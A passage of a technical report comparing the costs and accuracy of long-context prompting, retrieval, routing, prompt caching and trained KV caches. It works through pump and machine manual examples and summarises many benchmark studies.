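| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, March | 30,000 to 500,000 | full history | 90%, assumed | 1.7 readings | 9th to 13th turn |
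| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, August | grows to 80,000 | full history | at most 50%, on part of the input | recurs as the conversation grows | 1st turn to never |
| Pham | 41,000 | full script | none | 5 readings, output not counted | 6th question per film |
| Hany and colleagues, embedding search | 163,000 | full text | 90%, measured | not counted | 1st question |
| Chen and colleagues | about 33,000 | agent searching the raw text | none, counts tokens | varies by system | about 2 questions (LightMem) or 32 (HippoRAG, doubtful) |
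| Shen and colleagues | 1,300 | full text or keyword selection | none, counts tokens | about 1.5 readings | about 3rd or 12th question |
| Elastic | 1,020,000 | full text | none | not counted | 1st question |
| *CodeNib* | codebases of many sizes | exact search of the same embeddings | not applicable | extra construction time | about 1,300 or 2,300 searches |

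## How do differences in answer quality change the comparison?

When Hamilton and colleagues tested questions about machine manuals, long prompts were more accurate than retrieval by embeddings, but each additional correct answer cost $1.47 at full token prices. With caching, it would have cost about ten cents. Other tests show that the accuracy gap depends heavily on the kind of question, and that long prompts are not always more accurate.

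### Two ways to get an answer wrong

A search can miss a passage that the answer depends on, while a model with the whole text in its prompt can still overlook the passage or fail to combine it with others. Different questions about the pump manuals expose these two weaknesses:

| Question | Risk with retrieval | Risk with the full text |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the P-40's intake filter need changing? | The manual says "strainer" and the search misses it | Small in the newest models |
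| How often at a dusty quarry? | The search finds the P-40 passage but not the general rule | The model reads both and does not connect them |
| How many of our pumps need a yearly seal check? | Some pumps are not among the retrieved passages | The model loses count or stops early |
| What is the warranty on a pump that no manual mentions? | The model invents an answer from similar passages | The same, and more often in longer prompts |

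Hamilton and colleagues give a real example of a linking question. A worker asks what would happen if a robot took 1,000 milliseconds to stop when its safety limit is 200. The answer requires the definition of the limit, the robot's stopping behavior and how the control system interprets both.

### Three machine manuals

The study used 162 questions about a manual milling machine, a computer-controlled lathe and a collaborative robot arm, and experts had checked the reference answers. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, answered every question in three ways: with all three manuals in the prompt, with passages found by embeddings, and with passages found by keywords. GPT-5 Pro then judged the 972 answers.

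| Method | Correct, mini | Correct, nano | Correct, both | Input tokens | Cost per answer | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full manuals | 75.9% | 70.4% | 73.1% | 247,754 | $0.1181 | 4.7 s |
| Embeddings | 67.3% | 63.6% | 65.4% | 8,399 | $0.0045 | 5.4 s |
| Keywords | 62.3% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 8,569 | $0.0046 | 5.1 s |

Long prompts cost 26 times as much as retrieval with embeddings, but the small differences in time between long prompts and retrieval were not statistically significant. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that search overhead, caching and network delays affect the time as much as the number of tokens does.

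Each model answered each question with both methods, which gives 324 pairs of answers. The long prompt alone was right in 52 pairs, and retrieval by embeddings alone was right in 27. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.005). A rough 95% interval for the long prompt's advantage in accuracy is 2 to 13 percentage points, but the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because every question is counted twice.

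Even with everything in the prompt, the models got 27% of the questions wrong. Some of these answers were arguably right. When the manuals lacked the information needed, the models sometimes answered that it was missing, and the judge marked this wrong because the reference answer assumed knowledge from elsewhere. This affected all three methods.

### The price of one more correct answer

The extra cost per question, divided by the extra share of correct answers, gives the price of one additional correct answer:

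($0.1181 − $0.0045) / 0.077 ≈ $1.47

The price was about $2.07 with the mini model and $0.71 with nano, whose tokens are cheaper. Because the accuracy gap is uncertain, the average could plausibly be from $0.90 to almost $5.

Every long prompt contained the same manuals in the same order, so a server could have reused their KV cache. The study's cost figures don't account for this reuse. At the mini model's full price of $0.75 per million tokens, 247,754 tokens cost $0.186, almost exactly the average that Hamilton and colleagues report for that model. With a 90% discount on the manuals, a long-prompt answer would cost 1.2 cents on average, 0.8 cents more than one based on retrieval. Each additional correct answer would then cost ten cents, or about two cents with the 95% discount available for several newer models.

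In a small workshop where someone asks only twice a day, the cache would expire between questions, and $1.47 is the more realistic figure.

### Does length itself lower accuracy?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the beginning or end of a prompt better than information in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle." Those models are long obsolete, but the finding led others to ask whether a long prompt makes answers worse even when the model finds all the relevant information.

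In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested models' ability to find facts in a long prompt separately from their ability to use them. They put the facts of a short problem first, the question last, and irrelevant text in between. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat the facts and the question word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on these problems fell by 24.2%.

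Replacing the irrelevant text with blank space reduced the damage but did not remove it. The researchers then masked the filler so that no token could attend to it, which left only the greater distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97% to 47%, probably because the model had seen few such distances in training.

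Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every addition problem, but GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics. Claude lost between 5 and 68 points, depending on the task. All these models are now several generations old.

Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B, a small model, copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only those facts. On school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler, its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

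Newer open models also get worse with length. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 of them on documents that a program had generated from a database, so the correct answers were known. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points. The eleven models that could handle 200,000 tokens lost an average of 23.9 points between the shortest and the longest texts.

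Scores fell most on questions that combine several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% to 82% on questions about a single document, but from 93% to 61% on counting, comparing and linking. The longer texts also contained more documents to count and compare, so part of the larger drop is not due to length itself.

Roig also asked the models about people and things that are not in the documents. GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7% of these questions at 32,000 tokens and to 72% at 200,000. Qwen3 Next 80B, the most reliable model at 200,000 tokens, invented answers to about 10%.

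The best closed models have improved so quickly that length hardly affects their ability to find things. The MRCR test requires a model to pick out one of eight similar items in a conversation. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens. By September, OpenAI reported 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

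Following long chains of facts is harder. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) gave eight models descriptions of real scientific papers with their references, and asked whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another. On chains of 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". Four of the eight models got no counting questions right. The prompt contained every necessary fact, and Tran and Saparov conclude that the models often stop searching too early. More reasoning effort did not reliably help. The quarry question needs only one such link, so these results are more relevant to audits and investigations than to everyday maintenance.

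Questions about a whole list can also make the answer expensive. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in nine of twelve task variants, but its accuracy fell drastically as the conditions became more complex. Models failed mainly because they ran out of output tokens. When the researchers raised the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens for five questions on which Opus had run out, it ran out again on some and wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens on others before declining to answer. At the current price of Opus 5.5, 50,000 output tokens cost $1.00, ten times as much as reading all the pump manuals from the cache.

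### Letting the model search for itself

Retrieval can involve more than one search. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) stored each text as files and let the model search for words, read a few paragraphs around each match, and search again with other terms if necessary. They compared this with putting the full text in the prompt.

The table shows their results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column gives the estimated cost of the full text if it were already cached, at a tenth of the input price.

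| Test | Correct, full text | Correct, selective reading | Cost per question, full text | Selective reading | Full text from cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (reports and legal documents) | 82% | 83% | 38¢ | 11¢ | about 4¢ |
| LOONG (financial reports, court cases, papers) | 79.3 (average score) | 84.6 | 68¢ | 16¢ | 7¢ |
| BABILong (facts hidden in books) | 70.7% | 94.0% | 52¢ | 3¢ | 6¢ |

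Selective reading was at least as accurate as an uncached prompt and much cheaper. In the first two tests, however, caching the full text would have cost even less, because the searching model uses tokens at every step.

The accuracy gain from searching in LOONG may have little to do with prompt length. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 3,900 tokens per question when it searched and only about 60 when it had the full text, so it may have done better because it reasoned more. In BABILong it wrote about the same amount either way, so the full text probably did hurt accuracy there. But BABILong's facts have nothing to do with the surrounding book, which also makes them unusually easy to find by searching.

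### Sending the whole text only when needed

A system can also choose between the two methods for each question, which is called routing. In Self-Route, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model first receives a few retrieved passages and either answers the question or labels it unanswerable from those passages. The software sends the full text only if the model labels the question unanswerable.

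If S is the cost of a retrieved query, A the cost of a long one and p the share of questions that go on to the full text, the expected cost per question is

S + pA

This is less than A, the cost of always sending everything, when p is below 1 − S/A. For the pump manuals with Opus 5.5, S is $0.02 and A is $2.00 without caching or $0.10 with a warm cache. Without caching, routing saves money if fewer than 99% of questions need the full text. With a warm cache, the threshold is 80%. If 30% of questions need the full text, routing lowers the average cost per question from $2.00 to $0.62 without caching, or from $0.10 to $0.05 with a warm cache.

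Routing makes long queries rarer, so the cache may not stay warm between them. Suppose technicians ask one question a minute and 10% of questions need the full text. A long query then arrives every ten minutes on average, and a five-minute cache has expired before 61% of these queries. The average cost rises to about 18 cents per question, more than the 12 cents for sending the full text every time. With the one-hour cache, it falls to about 3 cents.

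In the study of machine manuals, a perfect router would send the full text only in the 52 of 324 cases (16%) that needed it. It would get 81.5% right, more than either method alone, at 2.3 cents per answer without caching. No real router could do this well, and some of the 52 differences are probably due to chance. Hamilton and colleagues recommend a hybrid of this kind, with retrieval as the default and the full text for questions where the system's confidence is low or several passages must be combined.

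Self-Route depends on the model detecting when the retrieved passages lack needed information. For the quarry technician's question, the retrieved P-40 passage looks like a complete answer, so the model is unlikely to request the full text. If the answer is nowhere in the manuals, Self-Route sends the full text even though the model's first response, "unanswerable", was correct.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Retrieve*, make the choice before any search. Their method, Pre-Route, shows a model the question, the document's title, type and length, and its opening lines. The model then reasons through a checklist, such as whether the relevant information is likely to be in one place or scattered. The expected cost is

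C + (1 − p)S + pA

where C is the cost of the routing decision. In their tests, C was about a tenth of a cent with a large model and 0.016 cents with a small one trained for the purpose, compared with 2.8 cents for reading 100,000 tokens.

The table shows results for Qwen3-235B. Numbers in parentheses are the share of questions that received the full text. LaRA scores run from 0 to 4, and LongBench v2 scores are the percentage correct.

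| Test | Always retrieval | Always full text | Self-Route | Pre-Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA, no reasoning | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.39 (41%) | 3.47 (29%) |
| LaRA, with reasoning | 3.33 | 3.51 | 3.34 (34%) | 3.43 (27%) |
| LongBench v2, no reasoning | 46 | 47 | 46 (57%) | 49 (39%) |
| LongBench v2, with reasoning | 45 | 52 | 50 (47%) | 50 (38%) |

Pre-Route matched or beat Self-Route in all four rows and sent the full text less often. When the model reasoned before answering, always using the full text was still the most accurate. Pre-Route might also help the quarry technician, since a question that mentions site conditions could suggest that the answer is scattered. But it decides without seeing the rule about dusty sites, so it can miss such cases too.

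### Adding the cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a wrong answer causes damage of E dollars on average, and the share of wrong answers is e with retrieval and e′ with the full text. The full text is worth its price if

(e − e′) × E > A − S

Rereading is worth the extra money only if a wrong answer costs more than it takes to get one additional correct answer. For the machine manuals, that threshold is $1.47 without caching and $0.10 with a 90% caching discount. If the same 7.7-point accuracy gap applied to the pump manuals, the threshold would be about $26 without caching and $1.04 with a warm cache.

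The gap in accuracy can be much larger. In the March study by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, accuracy was 33 percentage points lower with the memory system than with the full chat history. Once built, the system saved about 0.23 cents per turn. If each wrong answer costs one cent, the extra errors cost an average of 0.33 cents per question, which is more than the system saves.

The same term belongs in the break-even formula for an index:

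N* = (B − (W − A)) / (A − S − (e − e′)E)

B is the cost of building the index and W the cost of the first long query. If the last term in the denominator is larger than the saving in tokens, the index never pays off, however many questions follow. For the $4.00 index that Opus 5.5 writes, and again a gap of 7.7 points:

| Damage per wrong answer | Index cheaper from, no caching | With a warm cache |
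|---|---|---|
| none | 3rd question | 21st question |
| $0.50 | 3rd | 39th |
| $2 | 3rd | never |
| $10 | 4th | never |
| $30 | never | never |

If retrieval is the more accurate method, as selective reading was in some tests, the term changes sign and the index pays off sooner.

A company should count refusals separately from wrong answers. A technician loses a few minutes if told that the manuals don't include a service interval, but may ruin a pump by following an invented one. If a model fabricates more in long prompts, giving it the full text could therefore cause more damage even if more of its answers are correct.

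Tiny differences in accuracy matter when errors are expensive. If a wrong maintenance interval costs $300 on average, being 0.7 percentage points more accurate than retrieval justifies sending all the manuals uncached. With a warm cache, 0.03 points are enough. Measuring the difference in accuracy to within one point would take more than 9,000 test questions if the two methods disagreed as often as they did in the manuals study. A company that can't run such a test should send the full text for questions where a mistake would be expensive, provided the model is reliable at that length, and use retrieval for the rest.

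## What else can be computed once and reused?

Besides a passage index or an ordinary prompt cache, a server can prepare other reusable data before questions arrive. For the pump manuals and a model shaped like Llama 3.1 8B, these other options cost between 4 cents and about $70 in chip time. The most expensive one trains a small KV cache to imitate a model that has the full text in its context. It saves the most memory, but its answers are often less accurate than those produced with the full text, and it is expensive to update.

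| What the server prepares | One-time cost | What each question then saves |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache of each passage | $0.04 | most of the prefill for the retrieved passages |
| Summaries or a graph | $0.09 | reading all but a few thousand tokens |
| Shortened KV cache of the whole text | $0.34 or more | rereading the text, and part of the memory |
| Trained KV cache | about $70 | rereading the text, and about 97% of the memory |

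(These are rough figures, at the chip rent of $3.50 an hour and the A100 speed used earlier. The last row extrapolates from training runs on shorter texts.)

### Caches of separate passages

Ordinary prompt caching helps little with retrieval, because a passage rarely follows exactly the same text twice. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites a commercial RAG service where such caching could serve only 8% of requests.

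The server can instead process each of the 1,250 passages alone and store its cache. When a question retrieves ten passages, the server joins their caches and runs prefill only on the question. Preparing all the passages takes about 8,100 trillion operations, a ninth of what it takes to process the manuals as one text, because each token attends only to tokens in its own passage. The computation saved would make up for this work after about 130 questions. The server can also avoid preparing the passages in advance by saving each cache the first time a question needs the passage, which takes no extra computation. The caches for all the passages take up 66 GB, as much as one cache of all the manuals.

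Joining caches that were computed separately creates two problems. The first is that the model processed each passage as if it were at the start of the prompt, so the positions recorded in the keys overlap. Software can correct this exactly by rotating the keys, without running the model again. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that no token has attended to the other passages, so the caches contain no information about how the passages relate.

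In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) compared processing a text in one piece with processing it in separate pieces and joining the results. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and invented records of 1,500 to 24,000 tokens. On questions that required two facts from different paragraphs, the model answered at least 98.5% correctly when it had processed the text in one piece, but only 20% to 51% from joined pieces. Shepard then gave the model access to part of the preceding text while it processed each piece. It needed 82% to 92% of the text to get 95% of the benefit, and this share hardly changed with length, so giving it only part of the text saves very little.

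Shi and colleagues compared repairs for joined caches on 2,150 questions, using five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. A score of 0 means the cache is no better than having no documents, and 1 means it is as good as processing all the passages together.

| Repair | One document | Several documents combined | Time to first token saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the positions only | 0.55 | 0.21 | – |
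| CacheBlend: recompute 15% of the tokens | 0.81 | 0.44 | 74% |
| LegoLink: recompute two tokens per passage | 0.73 | 0.46 | 89% |
| KVPacket: add a few trained tokens around each passage | 0.74 | 0.52 | 90% |

On questions that combine documents, these repairs recover at most about half of the benefit. Another method, KVCOMM, recovered nearly all of it, but it processes everything from scratch when a question involves documents it has not seen, so it reduced the time by only 18%.

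If the company revises a manual, the server only has to reprocess the changed passages. A new model normally requires new caches for everything, but a new version of the same model can sometimes reuse the old ones. Shi and colleagues let one version read caches written by another, and most repairs lost less than 0.02 on average on a quality scale from 0 to 1. KVPacket lost up to 0.146, and retraining its added tokens to fix this took about 20 GPU-hours.

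### Summaries and graphs

A model can also write new text about the manuals for the software to search. In *RAPTOR*, Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) group similar passages, have a model summarize each group, and then group and summarize the summaries. A search can return original passages or summaries from any level.

If each summary is a fifth as long as the text it covers, all levels together come to 1/5 + 1/25 + ..., or a quarter of the original. For the pump manuals, Claude Opus 5.5 would read 625,000 tokens and write 125,000, which costs $5.00. By the break-even formula, writing the summaries pays off from the third question without caching and from the 33rd with a warm cache.

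*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraphRAG, in which a model lists the people, things and relationships in every passage. Software divides the resulting graph into clusters of closely connected items, and the model summarizes each cluster. To answer a question about the whole collection, the model drafts a partial answer from each summary and merges them.

The researchers tested this on questions such as "What are the main themes of the collection?" On podcast transcripts of about a million tokens, a judge model rated GraphRAG's answers more comprehensive than plain passage retrieval's in 72% to 83% of comparisons. Plain retrieval gave more direct answers. The judge compared coverage, which doesn't show that the answers were correct. Building the graph took 281 minutes.

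Such an index could help answer a question like which manuals disagree about lubricants. It helps little with finding single facts, and building it can take far more computation than it saves, as with the HippoRAG graph described earlier.

A text index keeps working when the company changes the model that answers questions. But when a manual changes, the model has to rewrite the summaries of the affected passages and every summary above them. In a graph, new relationships can also change which items belong to a cluster.

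### Reasoning before the question arrives

In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about a text while no one was waiting for an answer. Given the pump manuals, a model might combine the P-40's 500-hour filter interval with the rule for dusty sites and write down "250 hours at dusty sites". Answering the quarry technician's question would then require retrieving only that note.

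In one study, researchers split mathematics problems into a context and a question. The model first read only the context and wrote down conclusions that seemed useful. Once the question arrived, it needed about a fifth as much computation to reach the same accuracy as it did without the notes. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on school mathematics and 18% on competition problems.

In the study, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5 when ten questions shared a context, assuming that a token written while the user waits costs ten times as much as one written in advance. Suppose the notes written in advance take as many tokens as twenty answers and cut each answer to a fifth of its length. With the tenfold price difference, the cost of ten questions would then fall by the same factor of 2.5. But Anthropic's batch discount only halves the price, so the notes would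 save money only from the 13th question.

The savings also depend on how predictable the questions are. Lin and colleagues estimated predictability from the probability a language model assigned to each question given the context, and preparation helped more with the more probable questions. A maintenance company could use its log of past questions as a guide. Notes can still be used after a change of model because they are ordinary text. But a revision to the manual can make a conclusion in the notes wrong even if it changes only one of the premises, so the software would need to record which passages each note depends on.

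### Shortening the KV cache without training

Many entries in a KV cache receive little attention, so software can drop some of them. H2O keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and a recent window. SnapKV keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt, where the question usually is. A reusable cache has to be ready before anyone asks a question, so KVzip has the model reconstruct the text and keeps the entries that matter for the reconstruction.

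Entries deleted from a stored cache are unavailable for every later question. When Shi and colleagues removed a quarter of the entries from joined passage caches, the score on single-document questions fell from 0.55 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Removing half lowered it to between 0.27 and 0.43. Joining the caches had already lowered these scores, but Eyuboglu and colleagues also saw quality drop when they compressed caches of whole texts to half their size.

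Attention Matching replaces some of the lost information. Suppose ten tokens have the same key, so that a query gives each of them the same score s. Together they contribute 10 × eˢ times the average of their values. The method can keep one key, add ln 10 (about 2.3) to its score and store the average value, which gives exactly the same result. Real keys differ, so the method uses least squares, a standard way of fitting numbers to data, to find the additions and values that best reproduce the full cache's attention.

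*Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with trained caches on texts of up to 138,000 tokens. Attention Matching came between deletion and training in how well it preserved the text. Trained caches did best on long texts, especially at extreme compression. On stories of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens, simple deletion could match or beat trained caches.

All these methods start from a full cache, so changing a sentence in the text means repeating prefill from that point and shortening the cache again. Switching to a new model means building a new cache. For the pump manuals, either update would take a few minutes of chip time.

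### Training a small cache: Cartridges

Eyuboglu and colleagues call their trained cache a cartridge. It has the same form as an ordinary KV cache but fewer entries, perhaps 2,048 per layer for a text of 100,000 tokens. Training changes only the cache's keys and values, not the model's weights.

First, software picks a random stretch of the text, usually 512 to 4,096 tokens long. The model writes a question or request about it, and a second copy of the model answers while seeing the same stretch. Five kinds of generic instructions, such as asking for a summary or a practical use of the information, keep the requests varied. In Shepard's runs, this produced 6,200 to 8,100 conversations for each patient record of about 11,000 tokens.

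The small cache starts as the real keys and values of the text's first tokens. On LongHealth, a test with fictional patient records, a cache that started this way reached 55.3% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for one that started from random numbers.

The model then processes each conversation in two ways, once with the stretch of text in view and once with only the small cache. Both runs give a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the cache to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first:

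Σ p(token | text) × ln [p(token | text) / p(token | cache)]

Suppose that with the text in view, the model gives "500" a probability of 0.9 and "250" a probability of 0.1, but with the cache it gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

A cache trained only to reproduce the text could recite it with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but it did badly on other kinds of question. Training on conversations fixed much of this weakness. However, the model is given only one short stretch of the text at a time when it generates them, so the training data contain few direct examples that connect distant chapters. For example, the P-40's filter interval and the rule about dusty sites would probably never appear together.

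On average across the benchmarks, trained caches matched the quality of prompting with the full text while using 38.6 times less memory and allowing 26.4 times higher peak throughput. The memory saving was up to tenfold for patient records and up to a hundredfold for scientific papers. The method also works on texts longer than the model's context window. The researchers trained a cache on a 484,000-token grammar of Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a model that could take in only 128,000 tokens. Translations made with the cache scored 11 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those made with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in the prompt.

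### When does a trained cache pay off?

Training a cache of this quality for an 8B model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, or four GPU-hours. At $3.50 per GPU-hour, that costs $14. Shepard's training took a similar amount of time, 5.03 GPU-hours for fourteen patient records totaling about 150,000 tokens.

Without caching, each question about a 100,000-token text requires about 4,200 trillion operations of prefill. If an H100 runs twice as fast as the A100 measured earlier, this takes 10 seconds and costs about one cent, so the trained cache pays for itself after about 1,450 questions. For the pump manuals, training might take 20 GPU-hours and cost $70, but rereading takes nearly three minutes per question. The break-even point therefore falls to about 410 questions, because training cost grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, while the cost of rereading grows faster.

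A trained cache saves much less time if the full cache is already in chip memory. Four full caches of 100,000 tokens fit on an H100 beside the weights, and reading all four to generate one token of each answer takes at least 20 milliseconds. Four 200-token answers generated together therefore take about four seconds, or one second of chip time each. With 26.4 times the throughput, the trained cache saves nearly all of that second, but it must answer about 15,000 questions to save as much chip time as was spent training it.

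Saving memory can pay off sooner. At the same rent, storing the full 13.1 GB cache costs 57 cents an hour, while storing one 38.6 times smaller costs 1.5 cents. A company that would otherwise keep the full cache in chip memory all day recovers the $14 after about 25 hours, no matter how few questions it receives. Moving the full cache to cheaper storage between questions would remove most of this advantage.

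These estimates assume that the trained cache is as accurate as the full text, but Shepard found that it was not. With Llama 3.1 8B on LongHealth, the full text scored 78.0% and the trained cache 55.0%. The best cache in a sweep of sizes still scored 11.4 points below the full text, although it was only 1.3 times smaller than the full text's own cache. The two studies used different full-text prompts for comparison. Shepard's contained one patient's record at a time, while Eyuboglu and colleagues put ten records in each prompt, which may have made the full text harder to use. With a gap of 23 points and a saving of one cent per question, the trained cache loses money overall if a wrong answer costs more than about four cents.

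### One cache per document

A single trained cache becomes impractical for a large collection, because the model has to use all of it for every question and revising one document affects the whole cache. An alternative is to train a cache for each document and load only the relevant ones, but separately trained caches interfere with one another.

In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) used Qwen3-8B to train a cache for each of twenty patients' records. With only the right patient's cache loaded, the model answered 73.6% of the questions correctly. With all twenty loaded, it answered 26.0% correctly, less than the 37.5% it got with no records. Eyuboglu and colleagues had combined caches successfully, but only in pairs.

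Shepard traced part of the accuracy loss from loading several caches together to repeated start markers. Each cache contains its own copy of this marker, which normally appears only once, at the start of a prompt. With eight caches loaded, accuracy fell by 26.3 points, and removing the extra markers recovered 13.8 of them. With two caches, the loss was too small for the test to detect.

Hardalov and colleagues instead trained the caches together. In a quarter of the training examples, other patients' caches were loaded as distractors, and the model had to use the right one. When all twenty caches were active during training, accuracy with all of them loaded rose to 77.8%, close to the 79.0% with only the right one loaded. Shepard tried a simpler version, taking 30% of each cache's training conversations from other patients' records, but it did not help.

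Training hundreds of caches together takes a lot of memory, so the software keeps only some of them on the chips and regularly swaps in the least trained. When a question arrives, an ordinary passage search finds the relevant documents and the server loads their caches. This was at least as accurate as putting the retrieved passages in the prompt and used a quarter to a third as many prompt tokens.

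How much a document's cache can be compressed depends on what the document contains. The table shows scores at different levels of compression when the model has only the right document's cache.

| Test | No document | Full document | 2 times smaller | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (patient records) | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| QuALITY (stories and articles) | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
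| QASPER (scientific papers) | 19.2 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 53.1 |
| FinQA (earnings reports with tables) | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 |

The paper's introduction gives the relative loss on financial reports as up to 5%, but in this table the loss is 6% at twofold compression and 66% at hundredfold compression. Pump manuals also contain many tables of exact numbers, such as service intervals and torque settings, so they may compress more like earnings reports than like stories.

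### Questions about something else

A technician may also ask the assistant for something unrelated to the manuals, such as converting bar to psi or writing an email. With an ordinary KV cache, the model can mostly ignore the manuals. Laguna and colleagues found that trained caches disrupt such requests more than the full text does, while simple deletion does little harm.

Researchers gave models 1,500 general-knowledge questions and 541 writing tasks with checkable requirements, each with an unrelated document in the cache. With trained caches, the models got more questions wrong and followed instructions less reliably. They also more often claimed that the document supplied an answer, or invented a quotation from it. This is predictable because every training conversation is about the document, so the cache is never trained to leave responses to unrelated requests unchanged.

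One repair is to mix general conversations into the training data and train the cache to imitate how the model responds to them with no document in its context. Making these conversations 1% of the data helped considerably, and the researchers used 5% in most tests. Larger shares eventually made answers about the document worse.

The other repair leaves the cache unchanged and uses software to decide whether to load it for each question. The software compares the question's embedding with those of the training questions and loads the cache if the average similarity to the ten nearest exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that only about 5% of unrelated requests would pass. The software accepted more than 90% of questions about the document and rejected more than 90% of the others. A wrongly rejected question gets an answer without the manuals, which could be worse than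 an answer from a model slightly distracted by an unneeded cache.

Models with trained caches also often answer as if the document contained evidence that it lacks, and neither repair clearly solves this. If someone asks about the warranty on a pump that no manual mentions, the router would probably still load the cache, because the question looks like one about the manuals.

### When the text or the model changes

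Updating a trained cache requires further training. Shepard started with one patient's record and added thirteen more one at a time, continuing from the previous cache. The updates differed in how much training data they included from earlier records. The test covered all fourteen patients.

| Method | GPU-hours for the last update | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 35.0% |
| Train on the new record only | 0.34 | 37.5% |
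| Add half of the earlier data | 2.62 | 51.8% |
| Add all of the earlier data | 5.35 | 52.5% |
| Train a new cache from scratch | 5.03 | 46.4% |

The test could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, so the last three rows may be equally good. Training on new material alone was cheap, but the cache lost so much of the older material that thirteen updates had almost no measurable benefit. The cheapest update that worked cost about half as much as starting over. For the pump manuals, such an update would cost about $35 per revision, compared with less than a tenth of a cent for new embeddings of one manual. With a cache per document, the company would retrain only the revised manual's cache, though it would probably need to load the others as distractors.

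A company could keep the old cache and add a correction to the prompt, but Llama 3.1 8B often still answered wrongly. Shepard used 6,000-token texts with one outdated fact and questions that required combining that fact with another. The model had answered each question correctly from a corrected text and wrongly from the outdated one. With a single correction beside the outdated text, it answered about a third of the questions correctly. With 511 other updates also in the prompt, that share fell to 9%, or 24% when a search selected the most relevant updates.

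The model used the correction far more often, in 93% of cases, when the correction stated the question it answered. A bulletin should therefore say "How often does the P-40's intake filter need changing? Every 400 hours" instead of giving only the new interval. But the model also adopted false answers in this format 88% of the time, so anyone who can add updates can change what technicians are told. The same weakness appeared with ordinary text in the prompt as with a stored cache, so it probably comes from the model and not from precomputation. Qwen3-8B used the plainly worded correction more often, in 58% of cases, and current large models may do better still.

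A trained KV cache, like an ordinary one, can't be used with a new model. The company can keep the training questions, but it has to have the new model answer them again and then train a new cache. A company that changes models every few months has to recover the $70 within that time.

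## How do token budgets shape what is deployed?

An agent is a model that works in a loop, requesting an action such as opening a file, receiving the result and deciding what to do next. Each call to the model contains the whole history so far, so the total bill grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, even at a flat price per token. Developers can slow this growth by summarizing earlier turns or by keeping most of the text out of the prompt. Since June 2026, several large employers have also limited what their staff can spend.

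### A quadratic bill at flat prices

Suppose each turn adds a tokens to the history, counting both what the model writes and what its tools return. The first request contains a tokens, the second 2a, and the last of T requests contains aT. The total number of input tokens is

a(1 + 2 + ... + T) = aT(T + 1)/2 ≈ aT²/2

If each turn of a conversation adds 2,000 tokens and resends the full history, 100 turns use 10.1 million input tokens, although the history is only 200,000 tokens long at the end. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives an input price of $5 per million tokens, so the input costs $50.50 without caching. With caching, the server writes 200,000 tokens to the cache at $6.25 per million and reads 9.9 million at $0.50 per million, for a total of $6.20.

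| Turns | Input tokens (millions) | Opus 5, no caching | Opus 5, with caching | Opus 5.5, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.55 | $12.75 | $1.85 | $0.99 |
| 100 | 10.1 | $50.50 | $6.20 | $2.98 |
| 200 | 40.2 | $201 | $22.40 | $9.96 |
| 400 | 160.4 | $802 | $84.80 | $35.92 |

With caching, the cost of writing to the cache grows in proportion to the number of turns, and only the cost of reading from it grows quadratically. If writing a token costs w and reading it costs r, the two totals are equal after about 2w/r turns. That is 25 turns for Opus 5 and 50 for Opus 5.5, whose cached input is cheaper.

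This growth comes from repetition, not from attention, so it would be the same for a model with linear attention in every layer.

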